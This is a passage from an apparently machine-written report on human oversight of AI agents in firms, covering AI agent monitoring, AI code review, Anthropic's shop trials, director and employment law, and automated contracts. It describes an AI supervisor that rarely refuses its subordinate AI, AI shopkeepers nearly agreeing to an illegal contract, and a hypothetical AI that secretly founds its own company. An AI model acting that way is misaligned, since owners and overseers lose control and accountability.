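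The people who monitor Anthropic's AI agents as a whole see almost only what software selects for them. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor examined their actions before they took effect. Of more than a billion decisions in August, it blocked one in 47,000, or over 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. At ten minutes each, those 50 would take one person slightly more than a working day. Anthropic's engineers also supervise agents in their own projects, so these cases are only part of the human oversight.

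### Code review under a mandate to double output

Software companies record who approved what, so the shift is easier to see there than in purchasing. To change a program, a developer submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI.

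Monthly pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much AI contributed, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among developers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. Nobody assigned the tools at random, and the size of the effect varies a good deal with the statistical method.

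Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The shares in this table come from He and colleagues. The last two columns convert them into approximate numbers, starting from 100 pull requests.

| Pull requests | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
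| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| With an AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

The company's staff reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the change carefully and found no problems. About half of all pull requests were already approved without comment before the mandate.

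One result counts against automation bias as the explanation. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, they found that those labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments and spent about 20 percent longer in review. Reviewers apparently did not trust AI's work more than their colleagues'. They had too much of both to review, which is the overload in Aghion and Tirole's model. Late in the study, the company also began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, giving up the human decision right for those changes as well.

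The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow an AI-written change. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports fatigue and reviews that are shallow or skipped. It also quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." StrongDM made this choice openly, but a company that requires human approval and gives its reviewers only a few seconds for each change may have hardly more control.

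The evidence that people lose the skill to check AI output is weaker. He and colleagues cite research in which AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their code, but for the claim that long reliance erodes the ability to evaluate AI output, they cite a conceptual framework rather than a test. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who took over code written with AI found it no harder to maintain. Their own study did not test anyone's skill. The skill could still plausibly be lost, because developers learn from reviewing one another's code, and it is mostly experienced people who can judge AI output. If AI does most of the writing and reviewing, it is unclear how beginners will get that experience.

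### Businesses that AI has run

In 2025 a version of Claude named Claudius began running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, choosing products, setting prices and dealing with customers. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic wrote in *Project Vend*, its first report on the trial, that it "would not hire Claudius" because the model made too many mistakes.

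Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went better. Claudius ran on newer models, could see what it had paid for each item and had better tools for researching suppliers. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a rule that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer.

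Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent. But when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused, and Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A company that appoints one AI system to supervise another may find that the supervisor rarely refuses a request.

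People kept more control of this business than its organisation chart suggested. Claudius had no means of paying, so every purchase went through a human. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Before Cash took over, Claudius held a vote on a name for its new boss. After an employee made an unsupported claim about the votes, Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. The humans in charge had to reverse that, and they could because they knew what was going on and controlled the system. A person who only signed what Cash had approved might have signed the onion contract.

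Anthropic's *Project Deal* removed the approval step. Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings on their behalf, and once trading started they did not consult the owners or ask them to confirm deals. The experiment ran four times, and in one of the runs employees actually exchanged the goods. Luna, the agent that hired two people for a gift shop, went further in a different way by making decisions about employees. These trials show that AI can take over many of a small firm's daily decisions, but they are weak evidence about a company whose mistakes could bankrupt it, because bad decisions in the trials did little damage.

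### Whether AI can make human decisions stronger

The calculation about 48 reviews a day depends on each review taking ten minutes and the manager picking cases at random. AI could change both. It could put five foundries' quotes on one page and point out that one leaves out transport. If that cut a review to two minutes, the manager could do 240 a day. If AI also ranked the day's 5,000 orders so that the 100 bad ones came first, the manager would catch 48 mistakes even with ten-minute reviews, compared with about one in a random sample of 48.

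In an extension of their model, Aghion and Tirole let the subordinate help in this way, by passing on information that makes it easier for the boss to investigate, which raises E. A human subordinate may prefer to keep quiet, since a well-informed boss is more likely to overrule him. He gains from speaking up only if β, the share of his best possible benefit that he can expect from the boss's favourite project, is greater than e, the probability that he is informed. If he is informed 95 percent of the time, their interests would have to match almost completely. An AI system would have no such motive for silence, and so could be a better subordinate in this respect than a human expert, as long as neither its training nor its seller has given it something like a stake in getting its way.

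Some evidence suggests that AI can do the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which AI systems receive the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. They succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Few human reviewers have time to rerun a paper's analysis.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which humans still set the direction but a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. Each person would then be responsible for the work of at least a hundred. This could work if people chose the goals and AI reliably brought them the few cases that needed human judgment. Anthropic reports that human code review is already its bottleneck.

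An AI checker is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the AI that proposes. Of the 100 bad orders in the earlier example, an independent checker that catches 90 percent of mistakes would miss 10. If half the mistakes come from a blind spot that both systems share, the checker would miss all 50 of those and 5 of the rest, or 55 in total. Claudius and Seymour Cash are a small example of a shared blind spot. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The survey can't show whether AI review failed to help or the most overloaded teams were the ones that adopted it.

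An experiment could show which view is right better than any of these figures. Brennick could plant known mistakes among the system's recommendations and randomly choose which buyers see the AI's explanations and which see only the quotes. If the explanations strengthen human judgment, the buyers who get them should catch more of the planted mistakes, including those not covered in the explanations, without rejecting more good orders. If the explanations mostly make people comfortable, those buyers should approve orders faster and catch fewer mistakes. Repeating the test every year with the AI switched off would show whether the buyers were losing their skill.

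Counting how often people overrule an AI system is easy, but the count is a limited measure of their control. Aghion and Tirole suggest such counts as a measure of real authority, but warn that subordinates stop proposing what they expect the boss to reject. A manager might never overrule a purchasing system that has learned his preferences, either because he is firmly in charge and it proposes only what he would accept, or because he has stopped checking its proposals.

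Good results don't prove that humans are in control either, since a company can make excellent decisions with almost no human involvement. The principal in the model still expected $86 of a possible $100 with E at 0.05 and α at 0.9. Suppose the software supplier then replaces the system with a version that serves the company less well, and α drops to 0.5. If the principal still understands half of her decisions, her expected profit falls from about $93 to $74. If she understands only a twentieth, it falls from $86 to $50, and she is much less likely to find out why.

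## Laws that require a human decision-maker

Some statutes require a human to hold an office, and others require a human to make a particular decision. They differ widely in how much the human must do beyond signing. A director who understands only a twentieth of what she approves, for example, still holds her office lawfully.

### Who may sit on a board

Many large American companies register in Delaware. Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a board of "1 or more members, each of whom shall be a natural person". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a legal person such as a company, so neither an AI system nor the firm that sells it can be a Delaware director. No official checks boards for this, but a shareholder who thinks someone holds a seat unlawfully can ask the state's Court of Chancery to decide.

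A human director who only signs would satisfy section 141(b), which covers only who can be a director. She also owes the company a duty of care, and she could breach it by ignoring everything. But the code makes light involvement easy. Directors may act without meeting if they all consent in writing, and a director can arrange for her consent to take effect when a future event occurs, up to 60 days later. She could sign in January to approve a purchase that goes ahead in February if an AI system reports that the price has fallen far enough.

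Section 141(a) allows a company to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so the directors can delegate to officers. Section 142, which covers officers, doesn't require them to be natural persons, so an AI system could do the work of a finance chief. It couldn't join the audit committee, because only directors can sit on board committees. In companies formed since July 1996, a committee also can't change the bylaws or approve anything that the law reserves for a shareholders' vote.

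It is less clear how far directors may rely on such a system. Section 141(e) protects a director who relies in good faith on company records, on officers and employees, or on "any other person" with expert competence whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI system is not a person, although its forecasts may end up in the company's records. Frank Fagan, in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that directors should be able to rely on an algorithm as they would on a subordinate, as long as they have good reason to trust it. Once software does a job better than human specialists, he expects oversight to shrink to little more than checking that it is up to date, since nobody checks a pocket calculator by hand. Katja Langenbucher, a legal scholar whom he cites, holds that a board must keep some discretion to overrule the AI. The calculator is a poor comparison for a decision such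 as a takeover, which is harder to check than a sum because the board may not find out for years whether it paid too much.

Britain's rule is weaker. Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a company to have "at least one director who is a natural person." If a company has none, the Secretary of State can order it to appoint one within one to three months, and disobeying is an offence punishable by a fine. The Act's explanatory notes confirm that any other director may be a company. In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule, under which every director would have to be human and any other appointment would be void, but ministers have brought it into force only "for specified purposes". According to *Appointing and resigning company directors*, a guide by the law firm Burness Paull, companies may still sit on boards for now. If Brennick were British, it could have one human director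 who signs and one corporate director that gets every decision from an AI system.

Some lawyers want to loosen these rules for reasons unrelated to AI. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2017) argues that companies should be able to hire a specialist firm to serve as their entire board. An AI-run firm could offer that service, but it would need its own board, so the law would still require human directors at that firm.

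### Decisions about individual people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Refusing a loan or dismissing a worker can qualify. The right belongs to individuals, so a decision that affects only a company, such as ordering castings from a foundry, doesn't qualify. The law makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human look at the case. National data protection authorities enforce the rule and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

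A token human sign-off does not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection regulators required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though someone at the bank formally decides. Inadequate review is difficult for an applicant to prove, because they see the refusal but not how long the bank's employee spent on it.

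Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI, which includes systems for hiring, dismissal and credit scoring, to build it so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone who signs off on decisions with none of these would not meet the requirements, but a trained overseer who could stop the system and almost never does might well meet them. Article 14 does not require a human to make each decision, although two people must confirm certain biometric identifications.

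National market surveillance authorities will enforce the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

California's new law is narrower and more specific. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text. An employer "shall not rely solely on an ADS" to discipline or dismiss someone. An ADS, or automated decision system, is software whose score, classification or recommendation assists or replaces human judgment. If the employer relies on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision with the data behind the output or with other evidence, such as personnel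 files or witness interviews. If the human can't do so, the employer may not use the output. The worker must receive a written notice that gives a human contact. The human-review rule doesn't cover hiring, so an agent like Luna could still pick a shop's staff in California but could not dismiss them by itself.

Merely signing off on the system's output would break this law, at least on paper. But the reviewer may use the same data as the system, so she can confirm that a low score follows from the attendance log without checking whether the log is right. The statute also doesn't define "primarily", according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), which predicts lawsuits over the term. The law does help workers in one respect, because once someone shows that an employer used an ADS, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that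 it followed the rules.

ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a manager needs an hour to corroborate a dismissal, at a cost of $50, and the penalty is the only risk, skipping the review saves money unless the state catches more than one violation in ten. Courts can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which makes skipping it riskier for a large employer. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed a clause from the bill that would have let workers sue for damages themselves.

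California also reserved some professional work for humans. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* describes AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. ITPro mentions a ban on lawyers handing core work entirely to AI.

### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho passed the first American law denying personhood to AI in 2022. It provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood", according to Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*. North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee followed. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022, some of which would also declare that AI isn't conscious. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating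 AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* explains that laws in Idaho, Utah and North Dakota stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. These laws need little enforcement, because a court would refuse to hear an AI system as a party. But they don't require a human to make decisions, or even to sign them. Idaho's law expressly leaves the legal status of existing corporations unchanged, so a corporation can do whatever its software proposes and keep that status.

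Ohio may go further. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personhood. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* (2026) reports that the bill would also bar them from being spouses, managers or property owners. A ban on AI managers would apply directly to company offices. Its effect would depend largely on whether "manager" means the title or the work, because a human with the title could again leave the work to the system.

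Critics call such laws premature. The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it says they close the question permanently, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* more usefully separates whether AI is conscious, a scientific and philosophical question that a vote can't settle, from whether to grant it legal personhood, a choice with benefits and drawbacks. One reason to refuse personhood, keeping humans accountable for harm, doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

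### A company with no members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may already allow a company with nobody in it. He starts from the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. An LLC needs no board, and its members can agree to run it in almost any way through a contract called the operating agreement.

Suppose Brennick's two founders form an American LLC to sell spare parts online. They sign an operating agreement that obliges the LLC to do whatever a particular AI system specifies, and then both withdraw. The LLC still owns its stock of parts and can still make contracts, but no member is left to overrule the system.

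*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* sets out a statutory argument that an LLC could continue without members. Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that states can adopt, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The Act prevents operating agreements from changing certain grounds for dissolution, including court orders for fraud, illegality or oppression. The 90-day rule isn't one of them, so the founders could arguably override it in their operating agreement. New York's statute comes closer to allowing this expressly, because it sets the limit at 180 days "or such other period as is provided in the operating agreement".

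One objection is that the law may not permit LLCs without members just because it doesn't expressly prohibit them. The 90-day grace period seems intended for finding a new member, and a judge could conclude that the drafters never imagined an LLC designed to operate without one. Fagan himself thinks that existing law probably prohibits entities without human managers, and that their status after the grace period is uncertain. Other business forms offer even less room for such entities. A partnership is an association of two or more persons, so it is hard to see how it could continue after all of them have left. A corporation's shareholders can sometimes agree unanimously to abolish the board, but they then hold its power themselves, and if the shareholder is another company, humans control that company.

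Bayern's LLC would also need a bank. He argues that a payment system doesn't require accounts to carry a person's name, since a bank could take instructions from anyone with the right passcode. But rules against money laundering generally require banks to find out who is behind a company. Even if a court accepted his reading of the law, a legislature could override it by making the 90-day limit mandatory.

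### Systems that run on without an owner

A system can also end up without an owner by accident. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that collects stories from the web, emails them to subscribers and takes their payments. If the record of who owns it disappeared, the newsletter would keep running. The economist Tyler Cowen worries about AI agents that create other agents without instructions, and he thinks nobody would own the new ones. An owner might also give up ownership of a system on purpose, to keep using its services without paying tax on its income. A tax-preparation program with no traceable owner could then undercut competitors that pay tax.

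Fagan would assign such systems to owners using old rules of property law. Under the doctrine of accession, a new thing belongs to whoever owns the thing it is most closely connected with, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. In his example, a company called Parent builds an AI system to find gaps between existing patents and tells it to make a profit. The system secretly sets up its own company to exploit the gaps. Present law doesn't allow this, because an AI system can't found a corporation without legal persons behind it. If the law did allow it, Fagan would give the new company to Parent, whose contribution made everything else possible, and Parent could be strictly liable for the new company's acts.

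Where nobody can trace an owner, he would apply the rule of first possession, so the first party to gain access to the system and take custody would own it and owe its taxes. If the system is worth less than it costs to capture, the government or a charity could pay a bounty.

Strict liability would make Parent pay for acts it may have been unable to foresee, but without it companies would have a reason to let profitable, dangerous systems escape their control. First possession would reward people for breaking into running systems, and a thief who had erased the ownership records could claim to have found the system abandoned. Requiring a waiting period and public notice, as some places do for lost property, would reduce that danger but leave the system ownerless for longer.

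### What an AI director would require

Deleting "natural person" from section 141(b) would not be enough to put an AI system on a Delaware board. In Britain, once the rule that all directors must be human is in force, ministers will be able to make exceptions, but only for "a person who is not a natural person", and every company would still need at least one human director. The *Companies Act 2006* also sets a minimum age of 16 for directors, which would be another obstacle to appointing any present AI system.

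The legislature would first have to decide whether the director is a model, one running copy of it, or a copy with particular instructions. British companies must notify the registrar when someone becomes or ceases to be a director. Brennick might have to file notices every month if each software update created a new director. Otherwise, an update could leave its shareholders with a director they had never chosen.

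Delaware's rules on conflicts of interest depend on what a director has disclosed and whether the other directors approved the deal in good faith. An AI director might have a conflict of interest with its vendor, or with another copy of the same model on the foundry's board, so the law would have to require disclosure of both. Good faith is also hard to identify in software. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Fagan cites, propose objective standards for AI, under which a court could compare the AI's decision with what a careful director would have done.

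Liability is harder to assign when a director is an AI. A human director who breaches her duty to the company pays it damages. If the company had to cover its AI director's breaches, it would be paying itself, so someone outside the company, such as the vendor or an insurer, would have to pay.

Insurers cover human directors because directors at different companies mostly make unrelated mistakes. If 10,000 companies with separate human boards each have a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and the total won't vary much. If the same model runs all 10,000 boards and one shared flaw would cause every claim, the expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion. A legislature that made insurance compulsory might find that no insurer offered it.

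Under Delaware's section 141(k), a majority of the shares can normally dismiss a director without giving a reason. To dismiss an AI director, shareholders would also need a way to cut off its access to the accounts that same day, and a rule on who runs the company until a successor takes over. Disqualifying an AI director would be harder. In Britain, bankrupts and people disqualified by a court are barred from every company board. If one model served as a director of 10,000 companies, banning the model would empty all 10,000 seats at once, while banning a single copy would leave 9,999 identical directors in office. The vendor might also alter the model slightly and apply again under a new name.

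### What a responsible human adds

The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote California's SB 947, says such laws are meant to keep AI "a tool controlled by humans". A human director can lose her savings and her right to sit on other boards, and a court can question her under oath. When a human makes the decision, a worker who thinks the attendance log is wrong can tell that person. Even a reviewer who reads little can refuse a plainly absurd dismissal.

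However, a human who only signs may take the blame for decisions she had no real chance of preventing, while the vendor and the owners keep the gains. Neither Delaware's code nor the British Act limits how many boards one person can join, so someone could make a living by signing for hundreds of AI-run companies. The legal scholar Orly Lobel, another of Fagan's sources, argues that in some areas the law should remove humans from decisions entirely, because their oversight does more harm than good.

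Whether a liable human examines what she signs depends on how much doing so reduces her expected liability. Suppose Brennick's only human director would need 200 hours a year to examine the AI system's main decisions, and her time is worth $60 an hour, so examining them would cost her $12,000. Each year there is a 4 percent chance of a mistake for which she would owe $500,000, an expected loss of $20,000. If careful examination halves the risk, it saves her $10,000, which is less than it costs, so she is better off signing without reading. If courts excused directors who had really examined the decisions, examination would save her the full $20,000, and she would do it.

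A bigger penalty could have the same effect, but it would also drive away people with savings and leave the job to those with nothing to lose. Excusing careful directors from the penalty looks better, provided a court can tell who was careful. Hours in a logbook are easy to fake, but a record of how many planted mistakes a director caught would be much harder, and a company could start keeping one without any change in the law.

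## Contracts made by AI systems and contracts made before them

A director who signs a contract without reading it still takes part in making it, but most purchases don't legally require a human signature. Brennick's software can already order castings from the foundry's software, and the order will bind both companies. Contracts made before such systems arrived raise a different problem, because they may still be in force when the economy their signers expected no longer exists.

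### How software binds the company that uses it

A contract normally comes from an offer and an acceptance, each expressing somebody's will. If Brennick's system orders 3,000 castings and the foundry's system accepts, no human has expressed anything about that order.

American legislators dealt with contracts made by software long before language models existed. The basic text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. West Virginia's version, published by its legislature as *Automated transaction*, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract between their users even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. The Act changes little else. According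 to a commentary published by the Alaska Legislature, it is not a general contracting statute, so the ordinary rules on matters such as mistake still apply.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) is broader. The UN General Assembly recommended it to governments in December 2024, but it has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under Article 5, a court may not reject a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Article 6 extends this protection to terms written in computer code and to prices that follow a changing market feed.

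Article 7 determines who the software's actions are attributed to. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this. If they haven't, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". To identify that person, the accompanying guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person doesn't need to have known about the particular order, and can't disown it just because it was unexpected.

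If Brennick's system orders 30,000 castings instead of 3,000, the order is still Brennick's under Article 7. The software vendor is not a party to it, though Brennick may have a separate claim against the vendor. The guide treats automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality, which rules out an AI system contracting in its own name.

Brennick might still escape the order. Under Article 8, the foundry can't rely on the order if Brennick could not reasonably have expected it and the foundry knew, or should have known, that Brennick didn't expect it. A salesman who had sold Brennick 3,000 castings every quarter for five years would probably have to call Brennick to check. UNCITRAL made this article optional because some drafters feared it would interfere with national rules on mistake. The article is also hard to apply when the foundry's software accepts the order by itself,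 since nobody at the foundry knew about the order.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade by mistake

The Singapore Court of Appeal had to answer that question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98 percent of its market-making trades, which come from standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. A program set Quoine's offers based on prices on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to those prices.

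B2C2, a trading firm, used software written mostly by its director, Maxime Boonen. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for when the exchange had too few offers to calculate a price from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. On 19 April, with hardly any offers left, the exchange's software flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, Boonen's fallback. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have sold for about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

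Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. A risk notice on its website mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that this notice had never become part of the contract.

That left the law of mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what B2C2 knew at the time of the trades, which nobody at B2C2 was watching.

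Four of the five judges asked whether the programmer, Boonen, had known or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. They considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect his firm against unforeseen events. The majority accepted this and added that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. They therefore held that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

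The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. B2C2 had little defence on that test, because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since B2C2 stood to lose only a windfall and nobody had suggested that reversing them would harm third parties.

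The majority's best argument is that the traders had chosen a method in which nobody would review a trade, and could have negotiated a right of review. Mance answered that the law of mistake has always helped people who could have written a better contract.

The majority relied on the fact that both programs were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input. A language model may give different answers to the same request, and its programmers have probably never heard of Brennick, so it would be pointless to ask what they knew about castings. The majority's test also covers what the person running the program learned before the contract was formed. If Brennick's manager noticed that the foundry's software was misplacing decimal points and let his own system keep buying, he could lose his bargain.

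Without a manager, nobody would notice a mistake, and a company harmed by one could hardly ever prove that the other side knew. Low and Mik, two scholars whom the court quotes, thought that a rule giving such immunity to everyone who contracts by algorithm could not be correct. Mance's test would work better, because a court can apply it without finding a human who knew. The court would still need evidence of what reasonable traders think, which may be harder to find once few humans trade. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on states of mind and decided to leave the matter to judges. Article 8 doesn't settle it either, because its wording doesn't specify when the other party must have known.

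### Gaps in a long contract

An incomplete contract doesn't provide for every possible future, and in practice every long contract is incomplete. Brennick and the foundry can agree what happens if a delivery is late or the price of iron doubles. They won't pay lawyers to write clauses for a thousand unlikely events, and they can't write any for events that neither has thought of. The economist Oliver Hart and his co-authors argued that ownership matters most in these gaps, because the owner of an asset decides on any use of it that the contract doesn't cover. If the contract doesn't specify whether the foundry may use the moulds to make parts for Brennick's rivals, the foundry decides, as long as it owns them.

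When circumstances change enough, the parties usually renegotiate. Suppose Brennick had signed for ten years instead of two, at $100 a casting for 10,000 castings a year. After seven years, robots cut the market price to $10. Over the remaining three years, Brennick must pay $2.7 million more than the castings are worth. It can raise at most $1 million of that without closing down. If Brennick closes, the foundry becomes one creditor among many and recovers perhaps $300,000. Any settlement between $300,000 and $1 million is better for both companies than enforcing the contract, although the foundry still loses at least $1.7 million of a valid claim.

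Brennick would have little chance of persuading a court to release it. Under the English doctrine of frustration, a contract ends when an event that is neither side's fault makes performance impossible or radically different from what the parties agreed. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), a music hall burned down before the concerts for which a promoter had hired it, and the court released both sides. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), a builder had agreed to build 78 houses in eight months. A shortage of skilled labour meant the work took 22 months and cost much more than planned, but the House of Lords refused to release the builder from the contract.

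American law uses the term impracticability. Under section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller is excused if an event upsets a basic assumption of the contract and makes delivery impracticable, but a rise in cost is normally not enough. Neither doctrine protects a buyer who agreed to a price that later looks absurd. Anyone who signs a twenty-year contract in 2026 would also struggle to argue that AI was unforeseeable, because newspapers have already covered the possibility.

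Even a successful plea of frustration usually only ends the contract, and the judge doesn't set a new price. Germany's highest civil court went further in 1923, after hyperinflation had made the paper mark worthless, when it held that a debtor could not simply pay off an old mortgage at face value in paper marks. The German civil code now lets courts adapt a contract if the circumstances on which it rests have changed fundamentally. A country that wanted its courts to adjust old contracts during very rapid economic change could start from that rule, but judges would then have to set a great many prices.

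### A promise kept to the letter

A promise can lose most of its importance even if it is kept. Suppose Brennick owes its retired head of production a fixed pension of $20,000 a year, and the economy grows by 20 percent a year with no general inflation. After twenty years the economy is 1.2²⁰, or about 38.3, times as large. The pension is still $20,000, but relative to the economy it is only about 2.6 percent of its original size.

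| Annual growth of the economy | Relative size of the payment after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74% | 55% |
| 20% | 16% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

With stable prices the pensioner can buy about as much as before, and more of anything that machines have made cheaper. But she will struggle to afford things whose supply can't grow, such as land in a particular town. If her rent started at $6,000 a year and rose in line with the economy, it would reach about $230,000, and a year's pension would cover about one month's rent. She would have no claim against Brennick, because it pays her pension in full and on time.

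She could have asked for a pension that grows. Some pensions rise with average wages, but under full labour substitution there would be no wages to average, so that clause would leave another gap in the contract. A pension set at a fixed percentage of Brennick's revenue would grow as fast as the economy if the company did. Brennick would then owe her about 38 times as much as at the start, and its owners would have much more to gain from getting out of the promise.

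### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI wrote a contract under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collected the public statements about it. In July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

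OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition may be adequate for a mission statement, but a court would struggle to apply it, because honest experts could disagree about whether "most" refers to the number of occupations or the value of the work, and about how skilled the humans in the comparison should be.

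In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a much more concrete definition, according to a TechCrunch summary that Willison quotes. Under an undisclosed agreement from 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Whether a system is able to generate that profit is still partly a forecast, even though a sum of money looks easier to check than human-level ability. Profit is also a poor measure of what a system can do, since a brilliant system might never earn $100 billion if rivals copied it within a month, and a mediocre one with a billion subscribers might earn that much.

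In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Until then OpenAI would have made the declaration alone, although it stood to gain from it. Reaching AGI would also matter less under the new terms, because Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI.

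In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms. OpenAI (2026) said its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft published the same text.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
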